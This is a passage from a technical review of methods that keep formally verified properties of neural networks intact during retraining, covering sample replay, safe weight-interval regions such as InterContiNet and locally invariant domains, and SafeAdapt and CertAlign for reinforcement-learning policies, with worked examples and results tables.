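| Census: properties kept, of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy (84.8% before) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 84.1 |
| Training time | 0:03 | 0:02 | 0:04 | 0:03 | 0:04 |

The full method kept all 102 properties, while plain retraining kept 47. The method added at most about nine per cent to the training time, except on Census, where training takes only seconds. Using the old data added more time in every case. Pham and Sun call the overhead negligible but acknowledge that the verification step scales no better than existing verifiers.

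For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the accuracies before and after retraining aren't directly comparable, because the later ones cover ten classes instead of five. The plain CIFAR-10 network scored higher than the full method, but according to Pham and Sun, it had completely forgotten the five old classes.

The Census results don't help us judge the method, because plain retraining also kept all ten properties. The ACAS Xu networks also lost little. Pham and Sun suggest that more properties fail the more the new data differ from the old, and these were the two cases where the data were similar.

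Some of the properties counted as lost after plain retraining may still have been true, because DeepPoly is incomplete and can fail to prove a property that is true. This is unlikely to matter much on MNIST, where an accuracy of 46.9 per cent suggests that the plainly retrained network had stopped recognising the old digits. It could matter for the five ACAS Xu networks, where a complete verifier might have settled whether the properties still held.

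### Which part does the work?

Samples alone kept 101 of the 102 properties, failing only on one ACAS Xu network. With the penalty added, only one network still needed clipping, also an ACAS Xu network. The penalty therefore didn't change the number of properties kept at the end of training. Pham and Sun didn't test the penalty without the samples, but it would have had almost nothing to act on.

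The penalty's effect on accuracy was mixed. The full method scored 3.4 points higher than samples alone on CIFAR-10, but between 0.1 and 0.9 points lower on the other three datasets. The results don't include variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

The samples also preserved properties much better than real old data did. On CIFAR-10, 250 samples kept all 25 properties, while about 5,000 old photographs kept four. Pham and Sun explain that the old data rarely satisfy a property's precondition. Real old data are better for accuracy, since only they represent the old task as a whole. On MNIST, the full method with old data kept every property and reached 93.2 per cent accuracy, which is a good reason to use both when some old data are available.

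Replaying samples from the preconditions and then verifying is simpler, and would have done nearly as well in these experiments. It would have lost only one property, which clipping saved. Replaying samples also preserved every property when Pham and Sun retrained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks four times in a row. Trainers could make the samples more effective by drawing them where the old proof had the smallest margin, or by adding the counterexamples that the verifier returns, as the repair loops do.

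### What 25 test images can show

The method made the most difference in the image experiments, where the properties cover very small regions. Ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, which are about 0.004 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. The radius of 0.001 used for CIFAR-10 is too small to reach the next level. The proof for a photograph therefore covers infinitely many inputs, but the photograph itself is the only one that such a file could store. On MNIST, the radius of 0.01 allows each pixel to change by up to two levels.

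In regions like these, the synthetic samples are nearly copies of the image at the centre, so training on ten of them amounts to rehearsing the same picture ten times. A uniform sample shifts some pixels up and others down, and most of the effect on the output cancels out. In the worst case, every shift moves the output in the same direction. If the output depended linearly and equally strongly on all 784 pixels of a digit, a random sample would typically move it about 1/48 as far as the worst case, or 1/96 as far for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

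This was enough because the radius was small. Once the network gives the central image the right label with some margin, it also labels the rest of the region correctly. With a larger radius, a network could label every sample correctly and still fail at a corner far from any sample. The ACAS Xu precondition covers a range of real flight situations, and it is the only case in these experiments where using samples alone failed to preserve a property.

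The small number of images also limits the conclusion. If similar properties each had an independent 89 per cent chance of surviving, all 25 would still survive about one time in twenty. The 25 results on each dataset come from a single retraining of a single network, so they aren't independent. They also cover only images whose surroundings the trainer had sampled, so they don't measure robustness at the other test images.

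Pham and Sun published their models, data, properties and certificates, so others can repeat the experiments with larger radii or more images.

### Training on whole regions

A loss can cover a whole region without relying on samples. Krukowski and colleagues train for robustness by running interval bound propagation on the box around each training image. They compute the cross-entropy loss from the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the right class and the upper bounds for all the others, and mix it with the ordinary loss on the image. Computing the bounds takes about twice as long as running the network once. They apply this method to the images of the current task, but a trainer could also apply it to the preconditions of stored certificates.

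On the small network, this means computing the loss at the interval minimum, 0.8 − 0.2k, instead of at ten random points, so protecting the square no longer depends on which points are drawn. The result still depends on the new term's weight. If the term counts as much as the new example, k settles at about 5.3 and the property is false. If it counts twice as much, k settles at about 2.6 and the network doesn't learn the new example. With a weight of 1.5, k = 3.8, so the property holds and the network learns the example. A trainer would have to find this weight by trial and error, verifying the network after each attempt.

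Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues object to leaving the proof until after training, because validating again may take too much computation or time, or need data that the trainer can't access. They prove a whole region of weights safe before retraining begins, but don't compare this with Pham and Sun's method. *SafeAdapt* (2026) takes a similar approach for networks that control an agent's actions, and notes that existing methods for retraining such networks don't formally guarantee that the networks will stay safe on the original task.

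*Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) uses "certified" to describe statistical guarantees about how well a network has learned. Unlike verified properties, these guarantees don't cover every input in a stated set.

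## Can every permitted update be proved safe in advance?

Ordinary verification fixes the weights and proves a statement about a range of inputs. A trainer can instead fix the inputs, let each weight vary within an interval, and prove the statement for every combination of weights in those intervals. The intervals form a *safe weight region*. An update that stays inside the region needs no new proof, whatever data or training method produced it.

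Suppose k in the small network can take any value from 0 to 3.9 and the other weights stay fixed. The earlier calculation for an interval network still applies, even though the inputs now range over intervals too, because only one weight varies. So y is at least 0.02 on the square. If training on the new example (0.7, 0.4) would set k to 6, the trainer moves k to the nearest permitted value, 3.9, a step called *projection*. The output at the new example is then 1.1 − 0.3 · 3.9 = −0.07, so the network has learned the label B. The property still holds because k is within the permitted range, and no verification is needed after training.

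The region is stricter than the property. It excludes k = 4.5, where the property is true and a complete verifier could prove it.

### Bounds for a network whose weights vary

When several weights vary, the region is a box with one dimension per weight. The only change to interval bound propagation is that each term in a weighted sum multiplies an interval for the weight by an interval for the value. The smallest and largest products always occur at one of the four combinations of end points.

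Suppose all six weights of the small network may change by up to 10 per cent, and the input is the corner (0.6, 0.4).

1. The first neuron's weights lie in [0.9, 1.1], so h1 lies in [0.9, 1.1].
2. The second neuron's sum is at least 0.9 · 0.6 − 1.1 · 0.4 = 0.1 and at most 1.1 · 0.6 − 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.3, so h2 lies in [0.1, 0.3].
3. The output is at least 0.9 · 0.9 − 1.1 · 0.3 = 0.48 and at most 1.1 · 1.1 − 0.9 · 0.1 = 1.12.

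Every network in this box therefore puts the corner in class A. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, this kind of calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

### Nested boxes

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) uses such boxes to learn a sequence of tasks. Its method, InterContiNet, finds a box Θ₁ where the network does well on the first task. The weights must stay in Θ₁ while the network learns the second task. The trainer then picks a box Θ₂ inside Θ₁ where the network does well on both tasks. Each later task gets a box inside the previous one in the same way.

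InterContiNet describes each side of a box by a centre and a radius, and trains them separately.

1. *Centres.* The program minimises the ordinary loss on the new task. It sets each new centre to the old centre plus tanh(μ) times the old radius, and training adjusts μ. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the centre can't leave the old interval.
2. *Radii.* The centres stay fixed, and each radius starts at the distance from the centre to the nearer end of the old interval. The program then shrinks the radii by minimising the worst-case loss until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy.

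The worst-case loss is the cross-entropy at the worst scores that the interval bounds allow. Robustness training can use the same loss, but with bounds that cover changes to the inputs instead of the weights. Minimising the loss without a stopping rule would shrink every radius to zero, because a smaller box has a lower worst-case loss.

On the small network, the old interval for k is [0, 3.9]. If training moves the centre to 3.8, the nearer end is 0.1 away, so the new interval can be at most [3.7, 3.9]. Throughout that interval, the output at the new example lies between −0.07 and −0.01. Any update that keeps k in the new interval therefore preserves the new label as well as the old property.

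To see why nesting limits forgetting, take weights θ in a later box Θⱼ and an earlier task k. Let B be the interval upper bound on the loss of task k over its own box Θₖ, computed when training on that task ended. Then

loss of task k at θ ≤ maximum over Θⱼ ≤ maximum over Θₖ ≤ B

The first inequality holds because θ is in Θⱼ. The second holds because Θⱼ lies inside Θₖ, and the maximum over a subset can't exceed the maximum over the whole set. The third holds because interval bounds are sound. The theorem in the paper has the second inequality reversed, which would put no upper limit on the later loss. Its proof uses the nesting, which gives the direction shown here, so the error doesn't affect the method.

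The same argument applies to accuracy. In one run on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the network reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on the first task. With the fraction set to 95 per cent, its accuracy on that task's training images could never fall below about 90.5 per cent.

Wołczyk and colleagues point out that finding a point shared by weight regions of arbitrary shape is NP-hard, whereas intersecting boxes is easy, because the intersection runs from the larger of the lower ends to the smaller of the upper ends for each weight. But the boxes leave out some safe weights. In the small network, if the weight on h1 is a variable a instead of 1, the property holds whenever a is positive and k is below 5a. These values form a wedge, which no single box can fill.

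### What InterContiNet achieved

The table gives the average accuracy over five tasks of two classes each, in per cent, after learning all of them.

| Method | Digits: task | Digits: domain | Digits: class | CIFAR-10: task | CIFAR-10: domain | CIFAR-10: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with no remedy | 96.27 | 64.58 | 19.01 | 64.74 | 69.22 | 15.56 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.01 | 76.90 | 18.90 | 67.33 | 70.26 | 11.83 |
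| Learning without forgetting | 97.03 | 82.76 | 49.37 | 93.03 | 76.97 | 13.89 |
| InterContiNet | 98.93 | 77.77 | 40.73 | 72.64 | 69.48 | 19.07 |
| Training on all tasks together | 99.74 | 99.03 | 98.49 | 93.11 | 90.54 | 82.72 |

On the digits, InterContiNet did best of the continual methods in the task-incremental setting, where each task has its own output layer, which no box restricts. In the domain-incremental setting, it scored about the same as elastic weight consolidation, and another weight-penalty method reached 84.41 per cent.

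The class-incremental result is more than twice that of the weight penalties. Wołczyk and colleagues attribute this partly to the network having all ten outputs from the start. The guarantee also depends on having those outputs from the start. The worst-case loss includes the scores of classes the network hasn't learned yet, so the box limits those scores in advance, but it couldn't limit the score of an output neuron added later.

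On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is very weak. Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction to 0.1, compared with 0.8 or 0.9 on the digits, so a network that reaches 90 per cent on a task is guaranteed only 9 per cent, which is worse than guessing in all three settings. They also used learning rates as low as 10⁻²⁰ for the radii. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues regard such values as a symptom of numerical instability, which they attribute to loose interval bounds.

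Even where the fraction is high, the guarantee covers only the training images. The program also uses running averages over the last few batches to decide when to stop shrinking, so a user who wants a firm number has to compute the worst-case accuracy on the whole training set afterwards.

InterContiNet also can't handle batch normalisation, a common layer type that rescales values using running averages, because later training data change those averages and nobody can bound them in advance. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore used AlexNet, an older design without such layers, for the photographs.

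Some later methods replace the hard limits with penalties. In *HINT*, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) argue that boxes are hard to train in a space with one dimension per weight. They use a *hypernetwork*, a second network that turns a short vector for each task into the main network's weights, and they put the intervals on that vector. But each new task changes the hypernetwork, and only a penalty at three points in each old interval limits changes to its outputs for earlier tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore say that the method isn't strictly sound. *InTAct* (2025) uses interval arithmetic to bound how far a layer's outputs can drift over a range of old values, and penalises this drift without forbidding it.

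### Searching for the largest region

InterContiNet accepts any box that meets its accuracy threshold. In a paper posted in December 2025, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest such box. Let φ(θ, x, y) be 1 if the network with weights θ misclassifies the example (x, y), and 0 otherwise. A *locally invariant domain* is a connected set T of weight vectors that contains the current weights and in which every θ′ has an expected value of φ(θ′, x, y), over the task's data distribution, of at most δ. With δ = 0.1, every network in T has an expected accuracy of at least 90 per cent. The definition allows other choices of φ, as long as lower values are better.

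If the current weights meet the limit, the set that contains only those weights is a locally invariant domain, but it permits no learning. Enlarging a region can only improve the best result on the new task that is available inside it, which is why size matters. Since the largest region of arbitrary shape is out of reach, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to boxes, replace the expected value by an average over a sample, and replace each φ by its interval upper bound. They then look for a balance point of

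L = size of the box + λ · (δ − average upper bound on φ)

The number λ, which can't be negative, acts as a price for breaking the limit. The program alternates between adjusting the box to raise L and adjusting λ, which rises while the average exceeds δ and falls otherwise. This is a *primal-dual* method. (The paper prints the two update rules with signs that fit −L instead of L.)

The small network has only one free weight, k, so the answer is easy to check. Measure the size of the interval for k by its upper end, K, and require the interval minimum to be at least 0.02. Then L = K + λ · (0.78 − 0.2K), and the balance point is at K = 3.9 and λ = 5. Since λ = 5, lowering the required minimum by 0.01 would widen the interval by 0.05.

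The search uses the probability that the network assigns to the right label instead of accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and gradient methods can't optimize it directly. The search may also end slightly outside the limit. The program therefore computes the guaranteed accuracy of the finished box, and the guarantee depends on this calculation.

### Staying inside, over several tasks

Projecting onto a box takes almost no computation, because each weight outside its interval moves to the nearer end. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues project after every training step, so that when one weight reaches its limit, the others can adapt. *SafeAdapt* does the same for policies that control an agent.

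With several tasks, the weights have to stay in the intersection of all the regions. On the small network, the new example requires k above 3.67 and the old property holds for k up to 3.9, so the intersection runs from 3.67 to 3.9. InterContiNet's interval was slightly narrower because it has to extend equally far on both sides of its centre.

The intersection always contains the current weights, because projection has kept them in the old regions and the trainer builds the new region around them. The procedure fails only if no weights in the old regions reach the required accuracy on the new task, or if such weights exist but training doesn't find them.

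A trainer who has kept some examples from every earlier task can do better. When learning stalls, the program uses those examples to compute a new region around the current weights, then resumes training on the new data inside that region. This helps because the old boxes were computed around earlier weights, and the current weights may be at the edge of one.

### A large region may be large in the wrong directions

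In one box for the small network, k ranges over [0, 3.9] and the other five weights are fixed. In a second box, all six weights may change by up to 20 per cent. The second box is also safe because, on the square, h1 is at least 0.64 and h2 is at most 0.4, so y is at least 0.8 · 0.64 − 1.2 · 0.4 = 0.032.

The second box is larger by volume, because the first has no width in five directions and therefore has zero volume. But only the first contains networks that learn the new example. The lowest output that any network in the second box can give at (0.7, 0.4) is 0.08, which is still class A.

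Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues met this problem in practice. Their search kept finding larger boxes, but boxes found early in the search allowed the best results on the second task. They suggest that the search widens the intervals of weights that have little influence on the output and holds the most influential weights almost fixed. Their program therefore saves boxes during the search. During training, it projects the weights onto the closest saved box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

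A more direct remedy is to use *look-ahead data*, a small sample that resembles the next task. The trainer uses it to estimate which weights the next task needs, and freezes the others before searching for the region. Frozen weights add no looseness to the bounds, so the intervals for the unfrozen weights can be wider.

In a class-incremental test on the digits, accuracy on the second task was 0.20 with an ordinary region. Freezing 82.5 per cent of the weights, chosen using look-ahead data, raised it to 0.73. These are averages over 15 runs, which varied considerably, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.18. Freezing 95 per cent removed the gain, leaving accuracy at 0.07 or lower. Without look-ahead data, the trainer can only freeze weights that matter to the old task, and the best accuracy was 0.39.

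The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the look-ahead data. If the next task differs from that data, the network may fail to learn it, but the guarantee for the old task still holds.

### Digits and photographs

In their main test on digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on five tasks and averaged the results of 100 runs. Their method was competitive with elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting in the class-incremental setting. Its average was also competitive in the domain-incremental setting, where it retained more of the first task. When they stored 15,000 old examples, it outperformed the replay method A-GEM in the class-incremental setting.

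A network that has learned only two digits is very confident that every input is one of them, so learning a third may take larger weight changes than the region permits. To get these results, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore added a loss term to the first training run that discourages confident answers on random noise. The guarantee is available for any starting network, but how much the network can learn within the region depends on its initial training.

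On CIFAR-10, a larger network, ResNet18, learned the first task, and later training changed only the classifier on top of it. In the domain-incremental setting, the method was more accurate than every baseline, though its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the baselines' actual accuracy. All methods did poorly in the class-incremental setting.

Learning two digit tasks took 43.2 seconds on average with the new method, 70.1 with InterContiNet and 16.1 with plain retraining. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to the search for the region, but by their figures the search took 12.9 of the 27.1 seconds added over plain retraining, which is less than half.

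### Text classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tested the method on text, using *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model produces from a piece of text. They trained a linear layer on embeddings from five models to recognise hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset. They computed a region that guarantees a minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, counting both classes equally, and then retrained the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets. In a similar test, they retrained an English sentiment classifier on other languages.

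In both tests, the guaranteed accuracy on the first dataset was well above a trivial level, and the retrained classifiers were more accurate on it than guaranteed. The constraint sometimes lowered accuracy slightly on the new datasets, but some classifiers matched or beat the baseline. These comparisons with the baseline are weak evidence, however. For hate speech, the baseline was elastic weight consolidation on embeddings from a single model, M2-BERT, so a classifier with different embeddings may have done better because its embeddings were better.

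Only the linear layer changed, not the language models, and this is the easiest case for interval bounds because each weight occurs once in a score. The bounds on the scores for any one text are therefore exact, but the bound on accuracy is still pessimistic. Suppose a weight may lie between −1 and 1. The network gets one text wrong only if the weight is below −0.5, and another wrong only if it is above 0.5. The calculation counts both texts as errors, although no network in the box misclassifies both.

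Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such regions to let customers fine-tune a language model without losing its safety training, but their experiments don't test this. In a deep network, loose bounds may effectively freeze the early layers.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) restricts updates to the weights of language models, but for a different purpose. Each weight in a compressed 4-bit file stands for a small range of values. The paper proves that training keeps the weights within a set for which the released file stays the same. Its results on learning and forgetting are measured rather than proved.

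### A sample, a distribution or a whole region

InterContiNet guarantees accuracy on a fixed sample. For example, the interval bounds can prove that every network in a box classifies at least 900 of 1,000 stored examples correctly, but the proof doesn't cover any other examples.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues aim to guarantee expected accuracy over a distribution. The guarantee covers new examples if they come from the same distribution as the sample. It holds only with a stated probability, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

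A verified property concerns every input in a region, including inputs that hardly ever occur. Neither of the other guarantees implies it, as the small network shows:

- Suppose the sample consists of one point, (0.55, 0.45). The output there is 1 − 0.1k, so the safe range for k extends to 10.
- Suppose the requirement is an expected accuracy of 95 per cent on points drawn evenly from the square. The safe range extends to about 7.3, where the network misclassifies a twentieth of the square.
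- For the property itself, the range ends at 5, or at 4 if the trainer relies on interval bounds.

An update to k = 6 would therefore satisfy the first two requirements but violate the property. Expected accuracy may be all that the user of an ordinary image classifier wants, but for a collision-avoidance network, the head-on approaches covered by property 3 may be too rare to affect expected accuracy.

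### What a finite sample costs

A guarantee of expected accuracy has to allow for the luck of the draw. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent measurements can stray from its expected value. If each measurement lies between 0 and 1, and the guarantee may fail with probability β, the accuracy on N examples has to exceed the required accuracy by

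√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

For 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the correction is √(2.996 / 2,000) = 0.039, or about 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an expected accuracy of 90 per cent, the trainer must show that every network in the box gets at least 93.9 per cent of the sample right. Halving the correction takes four times as many examples. The replay version draws 200 stored examples per task, for which the correction would be 8.7 points.

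The paper also uses Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only a limit on the variance. For accuracy, the variance is at most 0.25, so the correction for the same 1,000 examples would be up to 7.1 percentage points.

Confidence also falls over a sequence of tasks. If five guarantees each hold with 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that all five hold may be as low as 75 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for all five together, the failure probability of each must be limited to 0.01, which raises the correction to 4.8 points.

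The guarantee assumes that future inputs for the old task will resemble the old sample. People often retrain because the inputs have changed, and in that case the guarantee covers only inputs like the old ones.

### Does the certifying sample have to be separate?

The paper's text describes an evaluation set held out during training, but its algorithm uses the same dataset to train the network and to compute the region.

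The sample has to be separate from the training data because Hoeffding's inequality requires the network to be independent of the sample. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network has memorised 1,000 examples whose labels, A or B, came from coin tosses, and that the region contains only its current weights. The network gets all of those examples right, so applying the correction to them would give a guaranteed accuracy of 96.1 per cent, even though the network is right only half the time on new examples.

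Fitting the box to examples held out of training is less risky, but the inequality still doesn't apply. The search adjusts two numbers per weight until the box just passes on those examples, so the box may fit them better than it fits the distribution they came from. The clean solution is to train the network on one dataset, fit the box on another and certify it on a fresh one.

With a fresh sample, applying the inequality once covers all the infinitely many networks in the box. For each example, the trainer records whether the interval bounds prove that every network in the box gets it right. The expected share of examples with such a proof is a lower limit on the accuracy of every network in the box, including whichever one later training produces.

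Saving several boxes causes a milder version of the same problem. In the digit experiments, the search saved ten boxes, one every 20 steps. Training may project onto any of them, so all ten guarantees must hold at once. With 1,000 examples, this raises the correction from 3.9 to 5.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the program saved a box every two steps, and 100 boxes would require a correction of 6.2 points.

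*A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) gives bounds that hold for many predictors at once, provided the calibration data is independent of the data used in development. If a trainer has to choose and assess a model on the same data, the assessment must correct for the other models the trainer might have chosen. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) proves that candidates clearly worse than the best add almost nothing to this correction.

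### Bounding inputs and weights together

To keep a verified property, the region must be safe for every input that satisfies the precondition. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) defines such a region as a set of weights for which every input in a set T gives an output in a set S. In a *Bayesian* neural network, the weights follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. Wicker and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to find how likely a network drawn from this distribution is to have the property.

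Their program draws weights at random, puts a box around them, and propagates the box and the whole input set through the network together. If the resulting outputs all lie in S, the box is safe. The total probability of the safe boxes, after merging any overlaps, is a lower bound on the answer.

The bounds are looser than in ordinary verification because both the inputs and the weights can vary. Suppose all six weights of the small network may change by the same percentage. Interval bounds can prove changes of up to 33 per cent safe at the centre of the square, but only about 21 per cent over the whole square. No network in the 21 per cent box can learn the new example, so the trainer has to choose a box of another shape, such as the one that lets only k change.

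Linear bounds are tighter than intervals but harder to obtain, because a weight times a value isn't linear when both vary. Wicker and colleagues use a standard trick known as McCormick's inequalities. If w is at least w₀ and z is at least z₀, then (w − w₀)(z − z₀) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives

w·z ≥ w₀·z + z₀·w − w₀·z₀

The right-hand side is linear in w and z, and a similar step gives an upper bound. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) automates linear bounds for networks with varying weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) deals with weight intervals that contain zero. These are a problem for methods that work backwards from the output, because such methods use the sign of the weight after each neuron to choose an upper or a lower bound for that neuron, and an interval that contains zero has no definite sign.

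Wicker and colleagues tried interval and linear bounds on a network with 512 hidden neurons that advises climbing or descending to avoid collisions. One property required it to advise a steep descent throughout certain regions. Using interval bounds, they proved in 136 seconds that this property holds with probability at least 0.9739. Linear bounds raised the figure to 0.9798 but took 723 seconds. On images of digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, they proved a probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images with interval bounds. The radius was only 0.001, less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

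Rejecting a box is easier than proving it safe, because it takes only one input on which the network fails for some weights in the box. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses attacks to find inputs on which every network in a box fails, which also gives an upper bound on the probability.

A trainer could combine these pieces by keeping the search for the largest region but changing its constraint to require a positive lower bound over the whole precondition, instead of a certain average over examples. The constraint would no longer refer to a distribution, so it would need no correction for a finite sample. Neither Wołczyk and colleagues nor Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this. Experiments by Wicker and colleagues show that a program can prove such boxes safe, but those boxes only had to cover the random variation of a trained network, and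 learning a new task may need much wider ones.

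## Can a learned control policy adapt without losing verified safety?

In *reinforcement learning*, a network learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot. At every step it receives the current *state* and picks an *action*, and training favours actions that lead to higher rewards. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. When there are few possible actions, the network usually gives each a probability, and the *greedy action* is the most probable one.

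The guarantees of expected accuracy in the last section assume that future inputs will resemble the old sample. A retrained policy can break this assumption by itself, because its actions determine which states it reaches next. Suppose a delivery robot has always turned left at a junction, so its trip records contain no states from the corridor on the right. After retraining, it may turn right. That turn is just as safe at the junction itself, but it leads to a staircase where nobody has checked the robot's behaviour. Testing the new policy on every recorded state would not have revealed the danger.

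### Covering every state where an action could be unsafe

*SafeAdapt*, posted in April 2026, doesn't rely on a sample of states. Its method covers every state in which the policy could make an unsafe choice, which requires a world with finitely many states and actions. One of its tests is Frozen Lake, a grid game in which an agent moves up, down, left or right to reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. The new task has the holes in different places. The method has four steps:

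1. *Label.* Someone supplies a function that marks an action as unsafe in a given state if there is any chance that the next state will be unsafe. In Frozen Lake, these are the moves that lead into a hole.
2. *List.* The program lists every *safety-critical state*, which is a state with at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions.
3. *Find a box.* Using the search for a large weight box from the last section, the program finds a box around the old weights in which the greedy action is safe in every listed state.
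4. *Adapt.* The trainer retrains the policy on the new task. After each update, the program projects the weights back onto the box.

Once the list includes every critical state, safety no longer depends on which states the new policy visits. If the agent starts in a safe state, its greedy action leads to another safe state, and the same argument applies there.

The list also contains states that the old policy never visits, where it may well act unsafely. In the experiments, the old policy therefore got extra training on safe actions before the program searched for a box. If the old policy still fails the safety test, there is no safe box around it and the method stops.

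### How much probability must the safe actions have?

Like accuracy in the last section, the greedy action changes in jumps, so the search uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a state has n safe actions and their total probability p is above n/(n + 1), the greedy action is safe:

1. The average probability of a safe action is p/n, which is above 1/(n + 1). The most probable safe action is at least as probable as the average.
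2. The unsafe actions share the remaining probability, 1 − p, which is below 1/(n + 1). No single unsafe action can have more than that.
3. The most probable safe action therefore beats every unsafe one.

The greedy action can be safe even when the total probability of safe actions is below the threshold. For example, if the only safe action has probability 0.25 and four unsafe actions have 0.1875 each, the total for safe actions is below the threshold of 1/2, but the greedy action is safe. This example comes from the appendix of *SafeAdapt*, although Proposition 1(4) in the same paper states that a total at or below the threshold makes the greedy action unsafe. The mistake doesn't affect the safety theorem, which uses only the converse, that a total above the threshold makes the greedy action safe.

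Below the threshold, raising the total probability of the safe actions can make the policy unsafe. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the greedy action is safe. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action becomes the most probable. The search therefore has to enforce the threshold, not just reward a higher total.

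For simplicity, the method applies one threshold to all states, based on the state with the most safe actions. If some state has three safe actions, every state must reach 0.75, even a state with one safe action, where 0.5 would be enough. A *temperature* setting partly offsets this strictness by sharpening all the probabilities without changing their order. In the example with five actions, raising each probability to the fifth power and rescaling gives the safe action a probability of 0.51, which is enough for the proof.

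### Results in two small games

The second game, Poisoned Apple, rewards an agent for collecting safe apples and penalises it for collecting poisoned ones. The new task moves the apples. *SafeAdapt* compares its method with plain fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on a 4×4 lake and a 5×5 apple grid. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. A trajectory is one complete attempt at the game. The first three columns of figures give results on the old task after the agent has adapted to the new one.

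| Game and method | Critical states handled safely | Safe trajectories | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
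| EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, plain fine-tuning scored 0.88 with every seed, which would fit a single mistake among eight critical states. Yet nine attempts in ten ended in a hole, presumably because the policy's route led to the state where it chose badly. In Poisoned Apple, the other methods also made unsafe choices in some critical states, but their trajectories never reached those states. A different starting position might have exposed the mistakes.

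The guarantee covers safety on the old task but not success. An agent that walks back and forth in a safe corner would satisfy it. On the old lake, the average reward fell from 1.00 to 0.90, so one agent in ten avoided the holes without reaching the goal. On the old apple grid, the reward fell by more than half, exactly as it did after plain fine-tuning. A box may contain no policy that performs well on either task.

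A further test used the same network on larger lakes. The new method stayed safe in every critical state on 4×4, 6×6 and 8×8 grids. On the 8×8 grid, its reward was 0.88 on both the old and the new task, while the other two methods still scored 1.00 on the new task. An average of 0.88 suggests eight runs rather than the stated ten, since each run scores 0 or 1 and ten such scores cannot average 0.88. EWC handled 79 per cent of the critical states safely on the 8×8 grid, up from 67 per cent on the 4×4 grid, but its share of safe trajectories fell from 30 to 12 per cent.

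The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because EWC had no list of safe actions to train on during adaptation and the settings include only one penalty strength. Verification after retraining is also easy in such small worlds, because the trainer can run the new network once on every critical state and check its greedy action, without bounds or a verifier. The box adds the assurance that the final policy and every policy along the way will pass this check.

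### When the assumptions fail

The proof applies only to an agent that always takes the greedy (most probable) action. During training, agents usually sample actions according to their probabilities in order to explore. If the only safe action has probability 0.51, a sampling agent would choose an unsafe one almost half the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect an agent while it explores, and it doesn't cover the new task's holes.

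The labels must also be correct, since the proof can't reveal an unsafe state that was left unlabelled. *SafeAdapt* emphasises that its method doesn't need a full model of how the world responds to actions, but someone still has to know, for every state, which actions could lead to an unsafe state in the next step.

Looking one step ahead is enough on a grid, where an agent next to a hole can always move away, but a car travelling fast toward a wall may already be unable to stop. The method assumes that every critical state has a safe action, which rules out such cases. To handle them, the label would have to mark the earlier action that made the crash unavoidable.

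### Preserving behaviour as well as safety

An agent that stays safe but forgets how to reach its goal loses much of its value. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli propose CertAlign, which keeps the updated weights within a set where every policy provably retains its behaviour on the old task. The three, who also worked on SafeAdapt, presented CertAlign at the ICML workshop *Continual Adaptation at Scale* in July 2026. They report that it was the only adaptation method they tested that preserved the old behaviour both provably and in practice, on Frozen Lake and the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. They describe the remaining ability to learn the new task as "non-trivial".

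If retaining behaviour means choosing the same actions as before, it is a stricter requirement than safety. When two moves are both safe, SafeAdapt lets the new policy switch between them, but CertAlign would not. The stricter requirement can only shrink the safe weight region, which leaves less room for learning the new task.

Lunar Lander also has continuous states. The lander's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a proof that covers only a list of states would leave gaps between them. Closing those gaps requires bounds that hold over whole regions of states.

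### Runtime shields

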